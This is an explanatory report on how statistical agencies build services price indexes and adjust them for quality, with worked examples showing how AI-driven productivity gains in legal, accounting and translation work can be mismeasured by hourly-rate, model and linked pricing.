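# Measuring quality-adjusted prices of services that AI is transforming

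## What a price index for services measures

A price index measures the average price of a fixed set of goods or services relative to a base period. If an index for legal services is 100 in 2025 and 104 in 2026, the same legal work has become 4 percent more expensive. A quality-adjusted index also removes any part of a price change that reflects a better or worse service. Statistical agencies compile such indexes for many of the services that people and firms buy, and the results are used in inflation targets, pension increases and estimates of economic output.

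Services have always been hard to price. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, notes in its *Services producer price index overview* (2025) that clients often consume a service as it is produced and that many services are one-off jobs for a single client, so a price collector cannot easily find the same item twice. Artificial intelligence makes this harder because it changes how firms produce a service and often what the service contains. A law firm that starts drafting contracts with a language model may charge less, deliver sooner, or check more clauses for the same fee. It may also do none of these and keep the saving. Inflation and productivity figures should differ in each case, and so should forecasts of whether lawyers will have more or less work.

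### Spending, price and quantity

Statisticians seldom observe the quantity of a service. They observe what people spent on it, and they try to split that sum into a price part and a quantity part. For one service at one price the split is trivial, since spending is price times quantity. For many services at once it takes some theory. Economists led by Erwin Diewert drafted the standard reference, the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), for the International Monetary Fund and five other bodies. In a draft chapter, Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, writes the split as a ratio between two periods:

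V₁/V₀ = P × Q

Here V is total spending in each period, P is the price index and Q is the quantity index. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, recount Wolfgang Eichhorn's proof that, with two or more items, no pair of formulas, one for the price level and one for the quantity level, will always multiply to total spending. Index makers therefore measure changes between two dates, which is why the equation uses ratios.

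National accountants calculate the quantity of a service, Q, by dividing revenue by a price index, P. A price index used this way is called a deflator. If P overstates price growth, Q understates quantity growth, and vice versa. Suppose law firms' revenue rises 5 percent while the true price of their work falls 5 percent. The quantity of legal work has then risen by 1.05/0.95, or 10.5 percent. If the index shows no change in price, measured quantity rises only 5 percent, and the accounts omit about half of the growth even though revenue was measured correctly.

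A small error in a price index can change whether real spending appears to rise or fall. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that in October 2026, nominal American consumer spending rose 0.3 percent, prices also rose 0.3 percent, and real spending fell by less than 0.1 percent. If the index had overstated that month's price rise by 0.1 percentage points, real spending would actually have risen.

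### Whose prices

Three official indexes recur in discussions of services, and they follow different transactions.

The consumer price index, or CPI, tracks prices that households pay. The US government uses it to adjust tax brackets and eligibility for assistance, and private parties use it to adjust wages and rents, according to *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. The bureau divides consumer purchases into 211 categories and the country's urban areas into 32 regions, then builds the national figure from these categories and regions.

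The PCE price index covers personal consumption expenditures, the household consumption recorded in the US national accounts. Its scope is wider than that of the CPI, which covers only urban households, while the PCE index also includes nonprofit institutions, as the Council of Economic Advisers' *Crosswalk Talk* (2023) explains. The CPI draws its weights mainly from surveys of households, and the PCE index mainly from surveys of businesses. The two indexes share most of their source data and move closely together. But the PCE index matters more for monetary policy, because the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) uses it to define the central bank's 2 percent inflation goal.

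The services producer price index (SPPI) measures the prices that service businesses receive, net of discounts and excluding value added tax. It includes services sold abroad but excludes imported ones, whereas a consumer price index includes imports. A French household's subscription to an American chatbot therefore falls within the scope of France's consumer price index but not its SPPI. The SPPI's main use is deflation, and the UK's Office for National Statistics, for example, uses it in the national accounts to convert revenue into output. Many of the industries it covers sell mostly to other businesses. Eurostat's examples include legal and accounting services, advertising and market research, where language models can do much of the work. If AI is making professional services cheaper, the first signs should probably appear in the SPPI.

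### Three formulas and one example

An agency needs a formula to combine many prices into one number, and the choice of formula affects the result. Three formulas cover most of what follows. In these formulas, p₁/p₀ is the ratio of an item's new price to its old one, s₀ and s₁ are the item's shares of total spending in the two periods, N is the number of items, and Σ means a sum over all items.

- Laspeyres: P = Σ s₀ × (p₁/p₀)
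- Jevons: ln P = (1/N) × Σ ln(p₁/p₀)
- Törnqvist: ln P = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₁/p₀)

The Laspeyres index is the cost of the old basket at new prices, divided by its cost at old prices. The Jevons index is the geometric mean of the price ratios, weighted equally. The Törnqvist index is also a geometric mean of the price ratios, but it weights each item by its average share of spending over the two periods.

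Suppose a client buys two legal services. AI halves the price of one, and the client buys three times as much of it.

| | Old price | Old quantity | New price | New quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | $100 | 10 | $50 | 30 |
| Court appearance | $100 | 10 | $100 | 10 |

Spending rises from $2,000 to $2,500, and contract review's share of it rises from 50 to 60 percent. The Laspeyres index is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, a fall of 25 percent. The Jevons index is the square root of 0.5 × 1, or 0.707, a fall of 29 percent. The Törnqvist index gives contract review a weight of 0.55, so its logarithm is 0.55 × ln 0.5 = −0.381 and the index is 0.683, a fall of 32 percent. Spending grows by a factor of 1.25, and dividing that by each index gives growth in the quantity of legal services of 67, 77 or 83 percent, depending only on the formula.

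The Laspeyres figure shows the smallest fall because its basket is fixed at the old quantities, so it doesn't reflect the client's shift toward the service that became cheap. Agencies accept this because the formula needs only old spending shares, which they have, while the Törnqvist also needs current ones, which usually arrive late. The IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* describes most national CPIs as Laspeyres-type at the upper levels. Agencies increasingly use the Jevons formula at the lowest level, where they often have no spending data.

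If prices fall and then return to where they began, a price index should show no overall change. A simple arithmetic average of the price ratios at that level fails this check. In the example, the average is 0.75 when prices fall. When they return, the ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.125, an apparent rise of 12.5 percent. The Jevons index returns to exactly 1.

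The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a weighted geometric mean within most categories but a modified Laspeyres formula for some, including physicians', dental and hospital services. The PCE index uses the Fisher formula, which is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres index, which prices the old basket, and the Paasche index, which prices the new one. In the example, the Fisher index is 0.685, almost the same as the Törnqvist.

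Two of these formulas use logarithms, as does much of the research on prices. A log change is the change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. A log change x is converted into a percentage by raising e to the power x and subtracting 1. Log and percentage changes are nearly equal when small, but they diverge as they grow, so a log change of −0.05 is a fall of 4.9 percent and one of −0.51 is a fall of 40 percent. Log changes are useful because they can be added. A price that halves twice has a log change of −0.693 each time, and the total of −1.386 converts correctly to a fall of 75 percent. Logs also turn the spending split into a subtraction, ln Q = ln(V₁/V₀) − ln P, so an error in the log of the price index produces an equal and opposite error in the log of quantity.

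### Holding quality constant

All of this assumes that the item is the same in both periods. When it isn't, the agency has to adjust for the difference so that it compares "like with like," in the words of the IMF's *Missing Prices and Quality Adjustment*. The most explicit method puts a money value on the difference. Say a firm charged $100 last year for a contract review. This year it sells only a fuller version, which also checks related agreements, for $110. If an analyst judges that the extra work was worth $25 at last year's prices, the fuller version would have cost $125 last year. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen 12 percent, from $125 to $110, although the invoice rose 10 percent.

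The adjustment depends on the $25 figure. Agencies can get such a figure from producers' costs or from a hedonic regression, which uses market prices to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. If the firm sells the same number of reviews as before, its revenue rises 10 percent. Deflating that revenue by the adjusted index gives a 25 percent rise in the quantity of legal service, while the unadjusted index gives no rise.

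### How demand responds, and what happens to jobs

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. (Economists commonly drop the minus sign that arises because price and quantity move in opposite directions.) Demand is elastic when the number exceeds 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. A price cut raises total spending on the service if demand is elastic and lowers it if demand is inelastic.

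Much of the argument about AI and employment turns on this one number. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the link in a few lines. Let an industry's output be q = A × L, where L is labour and A is output per worker. In a competitive market the price equals the labour cost of a unit, p = w/A, where w is the wage. If buyers want D(p) units at that price, the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. Now let productivity A rise by g in logs. The price falls by g, so demand rises by the elasticity, ε, times g. But each unit now takes less labour, again by g. The net effect is

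change in ln L = (ε − 1) × g

When productivity doubles, g is ln 2, or 0.693. With an elasticity of 0.5, the log change in employment is −0.347, a loss of about 29 percent of jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is +0.347, a gain of about 41 percent. At an elasticity of 1, employment does not change. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post by the economist Alex Imas, describes the extreme case, in which ten workers go from making one calculator a day each to making ten, but customers still want only about ten in all. Nine of the workers lose their jobs, which is what the formula gives for an elasticity of zero.

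The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the productivity gains in most real-world workplace experiments at 15 to 30 percent, well short of a doubling. At 30 percent, the same two elasticities imply that jobs would fall by 12 percent or rise by 14 percent.

Rising productivity can increase employment in an industry in one period and reduce it in another. Bessen reports that labour productivity in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so employment grew. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, partly because of trade. Bessen's explanation is that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. A price cut opens up many new uses when most are still too expensive, but it adds little consumption once people have all the cloth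 they want. An elasticity measured for a service last year may therefore be a poor guide to demand after the service's price has halved.

The formula needs other assumptions, and several of them may not hold for AI. The least likely to hold is full pass-through, meaning that the whole productivity gain reaches the buyer as a lower price. If only a fraction φ of the log gain does, the condition becomes (φε − 1) × g. With half of the gain passed on and an elasticity of 1.5, doubling productivity reduces employment by 16 percent instead of raising it. Employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded 2. The derivation also holds wages and incomes constant and treats the industry as a small part of the economy. If AI made people richer in general, they would buy more legal advice at any given price. Finally, the derivation assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing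 them outright. Bessen judged complete replacement to be rare, but the evidence came from earlier waves of automation.

Buyers respond to quality and speed of delivery as well as to the fee, so the price in D(p) should be quality-adjusted. Researchers already have difficulty separating the effect of price from everything else that affects demand, and a faulty index will also bias any elasticity they estimate with it. The Argument reported that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" for economic data, partly because suitable figures are scarce.

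### The price of AI and the price of a service made with AI

People who write about falling AI prices often confuse two prices. One is the price of AI itself, which is what a developer charges for access to a model, usually per token (a short chunk of text). The other is the price of a service produced with AI, such as legal advice. A law firm pays the first price as a cost of doing business, but only the second matters to its client.

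The price of AI and the price of a service that uses it can move separately. Suppose a contract review costs a firm $100 to produce, of which $2 goes on AI and the rest on lawyers' time and overheads. If the price of AI drops by 90 percent, the firm saves $1.80, and the client may never notice. Suppose instead that the price of AI stays the same but the firm uses AI to do $50 worth of the lawyers' work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about $0.03 of AI. At that rate, the firm would spend $1.50 on AI to replace the $50 of labour, and the cost of the review would fall by nearly half, to $51.50. How much the client's bill falls depends on how much of the saving the firm passes on.

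Each price also has its own elasticity. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. Chang (2026) applies the idea to law in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, arguing that AI will expand legal work by lowering the effective cost of legal services. For lower prices alone to have this effect, clients' demand for legal services must have an elasticity above 1, and higher still if firms keep part of the saving. Rapid growth in token use would not show that demand is this elastic, because law firms could use ten times as many tokens and still serve the same number of clients.

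## How statistical agencies define a service and collect its price

Before collecting any price, a statistical agency has to decide which industry each seller belongs to. A law firm and a software company may sell the same contract review, but the two sales enter different price indexes. The US producer price index (PPI) covers both goods and services, so its services part serves as a services producer price index (SPPI). *Producer Price Indexes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, describes a separate sample for every industry in the North American Industry Classification System. European agencies use a common classification of products, the CPA, which makes their indexes broadly comparable. Eurostat includes nearly all market services in the scope of the SPPI, apart from finance and insurance, but national coverage can be narrower. The UK's Office for National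 Statistics doesn't yet produce an index for every service industry and calls its total a partial estimate.

Classifying prices by industry can hide savings when AI moves work from one industry to another. Suppose a company has been paying a law firm $100 for each contract review and switches to a software supplier that charges $20. The company now pays 80 percent less. But the legal index tracks law firms' prices and the software index tracks the supplier's, so neither index falls if the law firm still charges its remaining clients $100 and the supplier's price was always $20.

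### Choosing firms and transactions

The American sample starts from a list of about 5 million establishments (single places of business), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from state unemployment insurance records. These records cover employers, so a freelance translator with no staff probably won't be on the list unless the bureau finds them in another source. The bureau then groups establishments into "price-forming units," such as several branches of one firm that operate as a single profit centre. If it expects prices to move differently across groups of units, for instance in separate regional markets, it samples each group separately. Within a group, a unit's chance of selection is proportional to its size.

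Ideally the bureau would measure a firm's size by revenue, but it often uses employment because the figures are easier to get. This could affect the sampling of firms that rely heavily on AI. If two law firms have equal revenue but one has 100 staff and the other has 10, the first is ten times as likely to enter the sample. The bureau adjusts each item's weight for the firm's revenue and its probability of selection, which should prevent a systematic bias. Still, few firms with low staffing relative to revenue would enter the sample, and each would carry a large weight, so the index would depend a good deal on which of them were selected.

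Firms in the United States can refuse to take part, whereas UK firms are legally required to respond. If a US firm agrees, a field economist from the bureau selects specific transactions through a procedure called disaggregation. The economist divides the firm's revenue into categories, picks one at random with a probability equal to its share of revenue, and repeats this within the chosen category until a unique service remains. Suppose litigation brings in 60 percent of a law firm's revenue and commercial work 40 percent, and contract review makes up a quarter of the commercial work. Each selection then has a 10 percent chance of landing on contract review. If the firm charges different prices for the same review, the economist also draws the type of customer, the size of the order and the type of contract. The firm then reports the price of a very narrow service, such as the review of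 a standard supply agreement for a mid-sized business client with a one-year contract.

The American sample has shrunk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 26,250 respondents and 105,000 price quotations in a 2014 filing to the government office that approves federal surveys. Its 2020 filing, *Producer Price Index*, gave 11,640 respondents and 61,250 monthly quotations, and by July 2025 the handbook's figure was about 50,000 items, including goods. Smaller countries collect far fewer prices. Ireland's survey covers about 700 companies and 2,700 products, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Services Producer Price Index* (2026). The industries it covers fall into 30 broad divisions, one of which combines legal and accounting services, so each division has about 90 prices on average.

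A price index leaves out new firms until the statistical agency draws its next sample. The US bureau redraws its samples more often in industries where technology is changing or many firms are entering and leaving, so it should pick up AI-based suppliers of legal or translation services sooner than it would in a stable industry.

### Setting the weights

In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights prices at two levels. It bases each item's weight on the revenue that the firm reported at its first interview, adjusted for how the bureau drew the sample. The weights that combine narrow indexes into broader ones come mainly from the economic census, and the bureau updates them about every five years. In July 2025 its handbook still listed the 2017 census as their source.

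A fixed basket distorts an index more as the basket ages. Suppose a service made up 2 percent of an industry's revenue in the year the weights come from and makes up 10 percent now. If its price halves, a Laspeyres index with the old weights falls by 1 percent, while one with current weights would fall by 5 percent.

The UK updates its weights every year and joins the annual indexes into one series, which is called chain-linking. The sales figures arrive late, so for the 2025 index the Office for National Statistics took sales from 2023 and used price changes to estimate their value in 2024. This keeps the weights fairly recent but makes the calculation more complicated. The Office for National Statistics (2025) found an error in its chain-linking that had led it to release incorrect producer price data, including SPPIs, between November 2020 and February 2025. It paused publication in March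 2025 and resumed in October.

### Asking for the price again

Most American respondents report every month through a secure website, while British and Irish firms report every quarter. Agencies ask for the current price and any change in the service or its terms. Analysts then query unusually large price changes. If a firm has halved a price because of AI, the cut will look at first like a typing error, and the figure will stand only if someone at the firm confirms it.

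When a firm doesn't reply, the US bureau assumes that its prices moved in line with those of similar items. If seven of ten prices rise by 5 percent and three are missing, the index rises by 5 percent. If the bureau instead treated the missing prices as unchanged, the index would rise by only 3.5 percent (with equal weights). Ireland's Central Statistics Office treated missing prices as unchanged until a recent review. It now uses the average change for the firm's business group, and has corrected errors in how it weighted firms (Central Statistics Office, 2026).

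These repairs and a few others changed the Irish index considerably. The previous index showed service prices rising 5.3 percent in 2024 and 0.4 percent in 2025, and the revised one shows rises of 3.8 and 1.3 percent. The revision had nothing to do with AI, but errors of this size in the old series could easily have hidden an AI effect of one percentage point a year or created the appearance of one.

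The averaging method assumes that firms that don't reply resemble those that do. If the firms reorganising around AI are the ones that stop filling in forms, the index will assign them the price changes of firms that aren't reorganising.

When a firm stops selling the service an agency has been following, the agency looks for a close successor and has to decide how much of the price difference reflects quality. There are specific methods for doing this. The agency often has to rely on the respondent to tell it that a service has changed. The Office for National Statistics acknowledges that recording only the "pure" price change generally depends on advice from respondents.

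### Ways of pricing a service

A hotel can state a price for the same service every period, but one-off jobs require other methods. The *Eurostat-OECD Methodological Guide for Developing Producer Price Indices for Services* (second edition, 2014) devotes a chapter to the main pricing methods before turning to individual industries. Agencies usually choose a method that matches how an industry bills its clients and that firms will tolerate.

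When firms sell a service repeatedly in the same form, such as a hotel night, a parcel delivery or a simple tax return, the agency asks for the price of one well-specified item. The respondent copies a figure from an invoice or price list, which takes minutes. The method assumes that the item stays the same and that the reported price includes any discounts. If a parcel arrives two days sooner for the same fee, the service has improved, but the improvement doesn't appear on the invoice.

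Contract pricing tracks the payments under a continuing agreement, and it suits cleaning, payroll, software maintenance and recurring audits. The price is easy for respondents to report because the fee is written down. Agencies using it assume that the supplier does the same work each period for the fee. Suppose an accounting firm charges a client $2,000 a month for bookkeeping and, after adopting AI, adds a monthly cash forecast at no extra charge. The contract price stays the same, so the index won't change unless the respondent mentions the forecast.

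A unit value is revenue divided by a count of units, such as tonne-kilometres of freight, minutes of phone calls or words of translation. Firms with good records can produce one easily, and it includes every discount. But it does not distinguish between types of unit. Suppose a translation agency sells 100,000 words of technical text at 20 cents a word and 100,000 words of general text at 10 cents, for a unit value of 15 cents. Cheap machine drafts then bring in new clients, and sales of general text rise to 400,000 words at the same 10 cents. The unit value falls 20 percent, to 12 cents, although neither price has changed. Splitting the figures by type of text removes this error, if the firm records them that way.

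Estate agents, some lawyers and some advertising agencies charge a percentage of the sum involved. Reporting the percentage takes a firm almost no effort, but the statistical agency needs more information because the fee rises with the sum even when the percentage stays the same. For example, an advertising agency that charges 15 percent on $100,000 of media space receives a fee of $15,000. If the same space costs $105,000 a year later and the commission has dropped to 14 percent, the fee is $14,700, a fall of 2 percent. To calculate this change, the statistical agency needs a separate price index for media space. It also has to assume that handling the more expensive purchase takes no extra service.

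Component pricing breaks a service into parts, prices each part and takes a weighted sum of the prices. It works for telephone packages, engineering projects and advertising campaigns, where a firm might quote separately for the concept, the production and the placement. Respondents have to split their prices into parts that they may never have sold separately, which can take effort. The parts also have to account for most of what the client values and exist in both periods. If AI merges the drafting and editing of an advertisement into one step, those two components no longer have their own prices.

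In model pricing, the agency and the firm specify a job precisely, and each period the firm estimates what it would charge for it. The method suits construction, architecture, consulting and other bespoke work. The job can be a simplified version of one the firm did recently. Of all the methods, model pricing takes respondents the most work, because someone who knows how to quote has to prepare a new quote that no client has requested. It assumes that a real client would pay the quoted price and that clients still want that kind of job.

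In hourly-rate pricing, the agency asks what a firm charges for an hour of staff time, usually by grade. Lawyers, accountants, consultants, engineers and programmers all bill this way to some extent and know their rates well. The agency assumes that an hour buys the same amount of service in the two periods being compared.

Practice varies between countries and between firms, but the common choices for six services that language models can partly perform are roughly these.

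| Service | Common ways of pricing it |
|---|---|
| Legal | Hourly rates by grade; fixed fees for routine work such as wills; percentage fees for some property work |
| Accounting | Hourly rates by grade; contract prices for recurring audits and bookkeeping; model tax returns |
| Translation | Price per word, line or page for a given language pair and type of text |
| Advertising | Hourly rates or model campaigns for creative work; commissions on media purchases; prices of advertising space |
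| Software development | Hourly or daily rates for custom work; contract prices for maintenance |
| Consulting | Daily or hourly rates by grade; model projects |

Five of the six rows include hourly or daily rates. The exception is translation, which is priced by a unit that the client receives. Some suppliers of AI customer service have gone further in that direction and charge for each conversation or resolved case.

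### What goes wrong with hourly rates

Suppose a law firm used to draft a contract in 10 hours at $300 an hour. With AI, it needs 4 hours and charges $330 an hour. The client's bill falls 56 percent, from $3,000 to $1,320, but an index of hourly rates rises 10 percent.

The price of a job is the hourly rate multiplied by the hours the job takes. The rate index tracks only the hourly rate, so it leaves out the 60 percent fall in hours. The index would move in the wrong direction even if hours fell by less. With a productivity gain of 30 percent, the top of the usual range in workplace experiments, the job would take 7.7 hours instead of 10 and the client would pay $2,538, or 15 percent less, but the rate index would still rise by 10 percent.

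Suppose national accountants use the rate index to deflate the firm's revenue, which has fallen to 44 percent of its old level. Dividing 0.44 by 1.10 gives 0.40, so the accounts record a 60 percent fall in the quantity of legal service, although the firm drafted as many contracts as before. The 0.40 is the ratio of new hours to old. Whenever revenue equals hours times rates, deflating it by the rates gives back the hours. Measured output per hour therefore can't rise, even if the firm drafts more contracts per hour.

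Grouping staff by seniority reduces the effect of changes in the mix of staff on the average rate. Statistics Norway's *Legal activities, price index* (2009) collected average hourly rates from law firms for partners, senior lawyers and junior associates, and separated business clients from households, foreign clients and public bodies. Suppose the 10 hours in the example were 2 hours of a partner's time at $600 and 8 hours of a junior's at $225, and the 4 hours are now 1 hour at $600 and 3 hours at $240. The average rate has risen from $300 to $330, mostly because the junior's share of the hours has shrunk. Weighting the two grades by their old shares of the bill gives a rise of 4 percent instead of 10. This measures the change in rates better, but it still doesn't account for the fall in hours.

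Norwegian firms could also report list prices where they had no invoiced rates. List prices don't include discounts, and a firm whose clients press it to share its savings from AI may well prefer to offer a discount rather than lower its list price.

The error changes if the firm moves to fixed fees and still charges $3,000 for the contract when the work takes 4 hours. The client's price hasn't changed, but if the firm reports its list rate of $330 an hour, the index rises by 10 percent. If it divides its revenue by its hours, it will report $750 an hour, a rise of 150 percent.

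### Adjusting the rate for productivity

An agency can try to correct an hourly-rate index by dividing it by an index of output per hour. In the example, work that took 10 hours now takes 4, so output per hour has grown by a factor of 2.5. Dividing 1.10 by 2.5 gives 0.44, which is the right answer.

The 2.5 is hard to estimate. Economists normally measure output per hour by deflating revenue with a price index and dividing by hours, but here they don't have the price index. They could assume a steady rate of improvement based on the past. At 1 percent a year, the adjusted index would be 108.9 after a year instead of 110, which does little to help if AI arrived during that year. Using a productivity figure from a similar industry has the same weakness if the two industries adopt AI at different speeds.

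Counting output directly, as audits completed or words translated, avoids the circularity but treats a simple audit and a difficult one as equal. If AI takes over the simple cases, the remaining work gets harder and the count understates what the staff achieve. An agency could instead ask firms each year how many hours a comparable job takes. That would work in principle and is close to model pricing.

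Agencies know about the problem. The programme for the September meeting of the Voorburg Group (2026), an international forum of statisticians who work on services, includes a session on hourly rates and quality adjustment in labour-intensive industries.

### Why model pricing can fail too

Model pricing, when done well, gives the correct result in the contract example. The firm works out what it would now charge for the specified contract and reports $1,320.

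But respondents have to fill in the form every month or quarter, so they have good reason to do it quickly. The easiest way is to open last period's worksheet and change only the rates. The worksheet still lists 10 hours, so the firm reports 10 × $330, or $3,300. The index rises by 10 percent, just as the hourly-rate index did, yet the agency may believe it has a price for a finished service. If the respondent instead guesses that AI has reduced the job to 6 hours, the reported price is $1,980, a fall of 34 percent rather than the correct 56 percent.

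The wording of a model job's specification can make a wrong answer more likely. Specifying "10 hours of legal drafting" fixes the input and almost guarantees a wrong answer. If the specification is instead "a signed-off supply agreement of 20 pages, covering these clauses, within five working days", it fixes what the client gets and leaves the firm free to change how it does the work. Good practice also requires real prices that include the actual profit margin and discounts, and regular updates to keep the model jobs representative. However, each new model job breaks the comparison with the last one.

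Asking for the hours and fee on a recent real job alongside the hypothetical quote would help an agency see whether a firm that now spends 4 hours on its real contracts is still entering 10 on the form. This would add to the burden of a survey that firms, at least in the US, can leave at any time. It also would not establish what a firm would charge for a model job that clients have stopped ordering, because the firm never negotiates that price with a client.

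### When no services index exists

When an agency has no SPPI for an industry, or has one that starts too recently, it uses a proxy. Regulators and other public bodies sometimes hold suitable prices. The Office for National Statistics, for example, takes telecommunications data from the communications regulator and rail fares from the rail regulator. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also looks for outside data whenever it renews an industry's sample, but reports that it has found only a limited supply.

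Consumer prices are another common substitute. The UK index for vehicle repair draws on them, and Ireland's statistical office uses parts of its CPI for the years before its own survey covered an industry. This is reasonable where households and businesses buy much the same service. It is riskier for legal or accounting services, since the fee for drafting a will may be a poor guide to the fee for legal work on a merger. Consumer prices also normally include value added tax, so a tax change can move them even when the seller's own price hasn't changed.

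When no closer measure is available, statisticians may use an index of wages in the industry or a general measure of inflation. Like an hourly rate, a wage index ignores the number of hours each job takes. It also leaves out the firm's other costs and its profit margin. If lawyers' pay rose by 4 percent while the price of the contract fell by 56 percent, the wage index would rise by 4 percent. Statisticians who use a general inflation index avoid assuming that productivity is constant, but they assume that the price of legal services moves with the average of other prices, which is what a researcher looking for an effect of AI wants to test.

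In its 2026 revision, the Central Statistics Office replaced the consumer price indexes it uses as stand-ins with ones that had tracked its own survey data more closely since each industry joined the survey. This is a sensible way to choose indexes for the years before an industry was surveyed. It is less reliable for industries that are still not surveyed, because a consumer index that tracked business prices closely before AI may stop doing so once firms serving consumers and firms serving businesses adopt AI at different rates.

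## How prices are adjusted for changes in quality

When a firm replaces a service with a different version, the statistical agency's old and new prices are for different services. The law firm in the earlier example replaced its $100 contract review with a fuller one at $110, and here we assume that clients get exactly 30 percent more from it. If the agency ignores the improvement, it records a price rise of 10 percent. If it adjusts for all of the improvement, it divides $110 by 1.3 to get $84.62 and records a fall of 15.4 percent.

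In general, the agency needs a number α, the ratio of the new version's quality to the old one's. It then calculates

quality-adjusted price ratio = (p₁/p₀) / α

Invoices don't show α, so the agency has to estimate or assume it. The common methods give very different answers for the same two invoices.

| Method | What the agency assumes | α | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Both versions are equally good | 1.00 | +10% |
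| Judgement | Half of the price difference reflects quality | 1.05 | +5% |
| Bridging | The price moved like those of similar services, which rose 4% | 1.06 | +4% |
| Valuing at cost | The improvement is worth the $6 it costs the firm | 1.06 | +3.8% |
| Linking | All of the price difference reflects quality | 1.10 | 0% |
| Full adjustment | Clients get 30% more | 1.30 | −15.4% |

### Comparing, linking and bridging

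Direct comparison requires only the two prices and a judgment that the versions are similar enough. Agencies fall back on linking because it requires no such judgment. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics handles items that disappear from its consumer price sample. If an analyst judges the replacement comparable, the whole price difference counts as inflation. If not, the bureau usually links the two items, and none of the difference counts as inflation. The bureau also replaces each item on schedule after at most four years, and it always links the old item to the new one when it does.

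Linking is easier to defend when the firm sells both versions at the same time. If some clients pay $110 while others still pay $100, the $10 gap is at least a market price for the extra checks. It can't be the right price for long if the checks are worth $30, because nearly everyone would switch. If the firm withdrew the old review on the day it launched the new one, the $10 is a mixture of improvement and inflation, and there is no way to separate them using the two invoices alone. An EU regulation rules out linking of this kind in consumer price indexes, according to *HICP*, a paper by Conflitti, Goldhammer and colleagues on the EU's harmonised index of consumer prices, which the Austrian central bank published in January 2026. The Austrian and Italian agencies still attribute the full difference to quality in some cases.

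Bridging estimates the missing price change from the average price change of similar services, as agencies do when a firm doesn't reply. An agency already has those prices, so the method is as easy to apply to services as to goods. But firms often change their prices when they launch a new version, and the prices of services that didn't change don't capture those changes.

### Judgement, and a corridor to check it

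Staff at Statistik Austria, the national statistical agency, grade each replacement by attributing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the price difference to quality, depending on how much important features differ. For the contract review, these grades give price changes of +10, +7.5, +5, +2.5 and 0 percent. No grade can produce a fall because the scale stops at the full price difference, even though the improvement here is worth three times that. Staff can instead enter a hypothetical old price for the new version, which would be $130 here. They do this mainly where added features have their own prices, as with equipment in cars or computers.

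The Austrian agency grades only a few services. In 2020 its staff attributed 25 to 75 percent of the price difference to quality for 0.7 percent of price observations in education and 0.1 percent in health. In communication, which includes telephones and telephone services, they attributed the whole difference to quality for 2.8 percent of observations.

Nobody has a correct index to compare these judgements with. Conflitti and colleagues therefore treat the results of direct comparison and linking as bounds, an idea they take from Eurostat, and check whether the official figures lie between them. They recalculated indexes for 12 products in Austria from 2011 to 2017 and ten in Italy from 2011 to 2018. For Austrian laptops and tablets, average inflation is −0.1 percent a year with direct comparison, −5.3 percent with linking and −3.1 percent with the official adjustment. Linking shows the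 fastest fall because it records the price cuts during each model's life but leaves out the rise in price when a new model replaces it, so linking doesn't always overstate inflation.

For the Austrian products, the official inflation rate is on average midway between the lower and upper bounds. Italian indexes are close to the lower bound and sometimes slightly below it. The study finds no systematic bias in either country, but the bounds provide only a weak test. For laptops they are five percentage points apart, so an index could be wrong by two or three points and still fall between them.

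The test also covered only goods, and the goods it covered made up about 3 percent of the weight in the Austrian index and 2 percent in the Italian one. It left out services on the grounds that quality adjustment plays a minor role there. But that role depends on how often agencies adjust service prices for quality, which may differ a good deal from how often services change.

For the contract review, the corridor runs from 0 to +10 percent, and the correct figure of −15.4 percent is far below it. Conflitti and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement can be worth more than the price difference, but they treat such cases as exceptions. These cases become routine when a service gets much better while its price barely changes. A statistician who used the corridor to screen estimates would then question correct figures and accept wrong ones.

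### Costs and client satisfaction

A statistical agency can adjust for an improvement by asking the firm what it cost to provide. Suppose a review sold for $100 last year and sells for $110 this year with extra checks. If the checks cost $6 to provide, the fuller review would have sold for about $106 last year, so the adjusted price has risen 3.8 percent. If the agency instead used the checks' value to clients, and that was $30, the adjusted price would have fallen 15.4 percent.

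The two figures suit different price indexes. A producer price index is meant to track what firms receive for output made with fixed inputs and technology. According to a discussion paper for the Ottawa Group, an international forum of price statisticians, agencies have traditionally adjusted producer price indexes for services on that basis. A cost-of-living index should track what buyers get. In a competitive market the two figures are close for small changes in quality, because firms keep adding features until the last one costs about as much as buyers will pay for it. The paper considers whether buyers' benefit would be a better basis for some service industries, using aircraft seats as its example. Buyers' benefit would probably be the better basis for any service in which a new technology has made a valuable feature cheap to add.

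The data requirement can be hard to meet, even though it looks modest. A law firm, for example, may not know what one extra check costs when the same staff do everything. In the US consumer price index, analysts use costs to adjust for quality only in rare cases, such as when an optional feature of a car becomes standard.

Statisticians can also ask clients directly about quality. A UK experiment used client-satisfaction indicators to adjust the prices of architecture and engineering services, where each building is different and the hours billed indicate little about the design. The statistician divides the price index by an index of satisfaction. If the average score for contract reviews rises from 7.0 to 7.7 out of 10, α is 1.10, so a 10% rise in the unadjusted price leaves the adjusted price unchanged.

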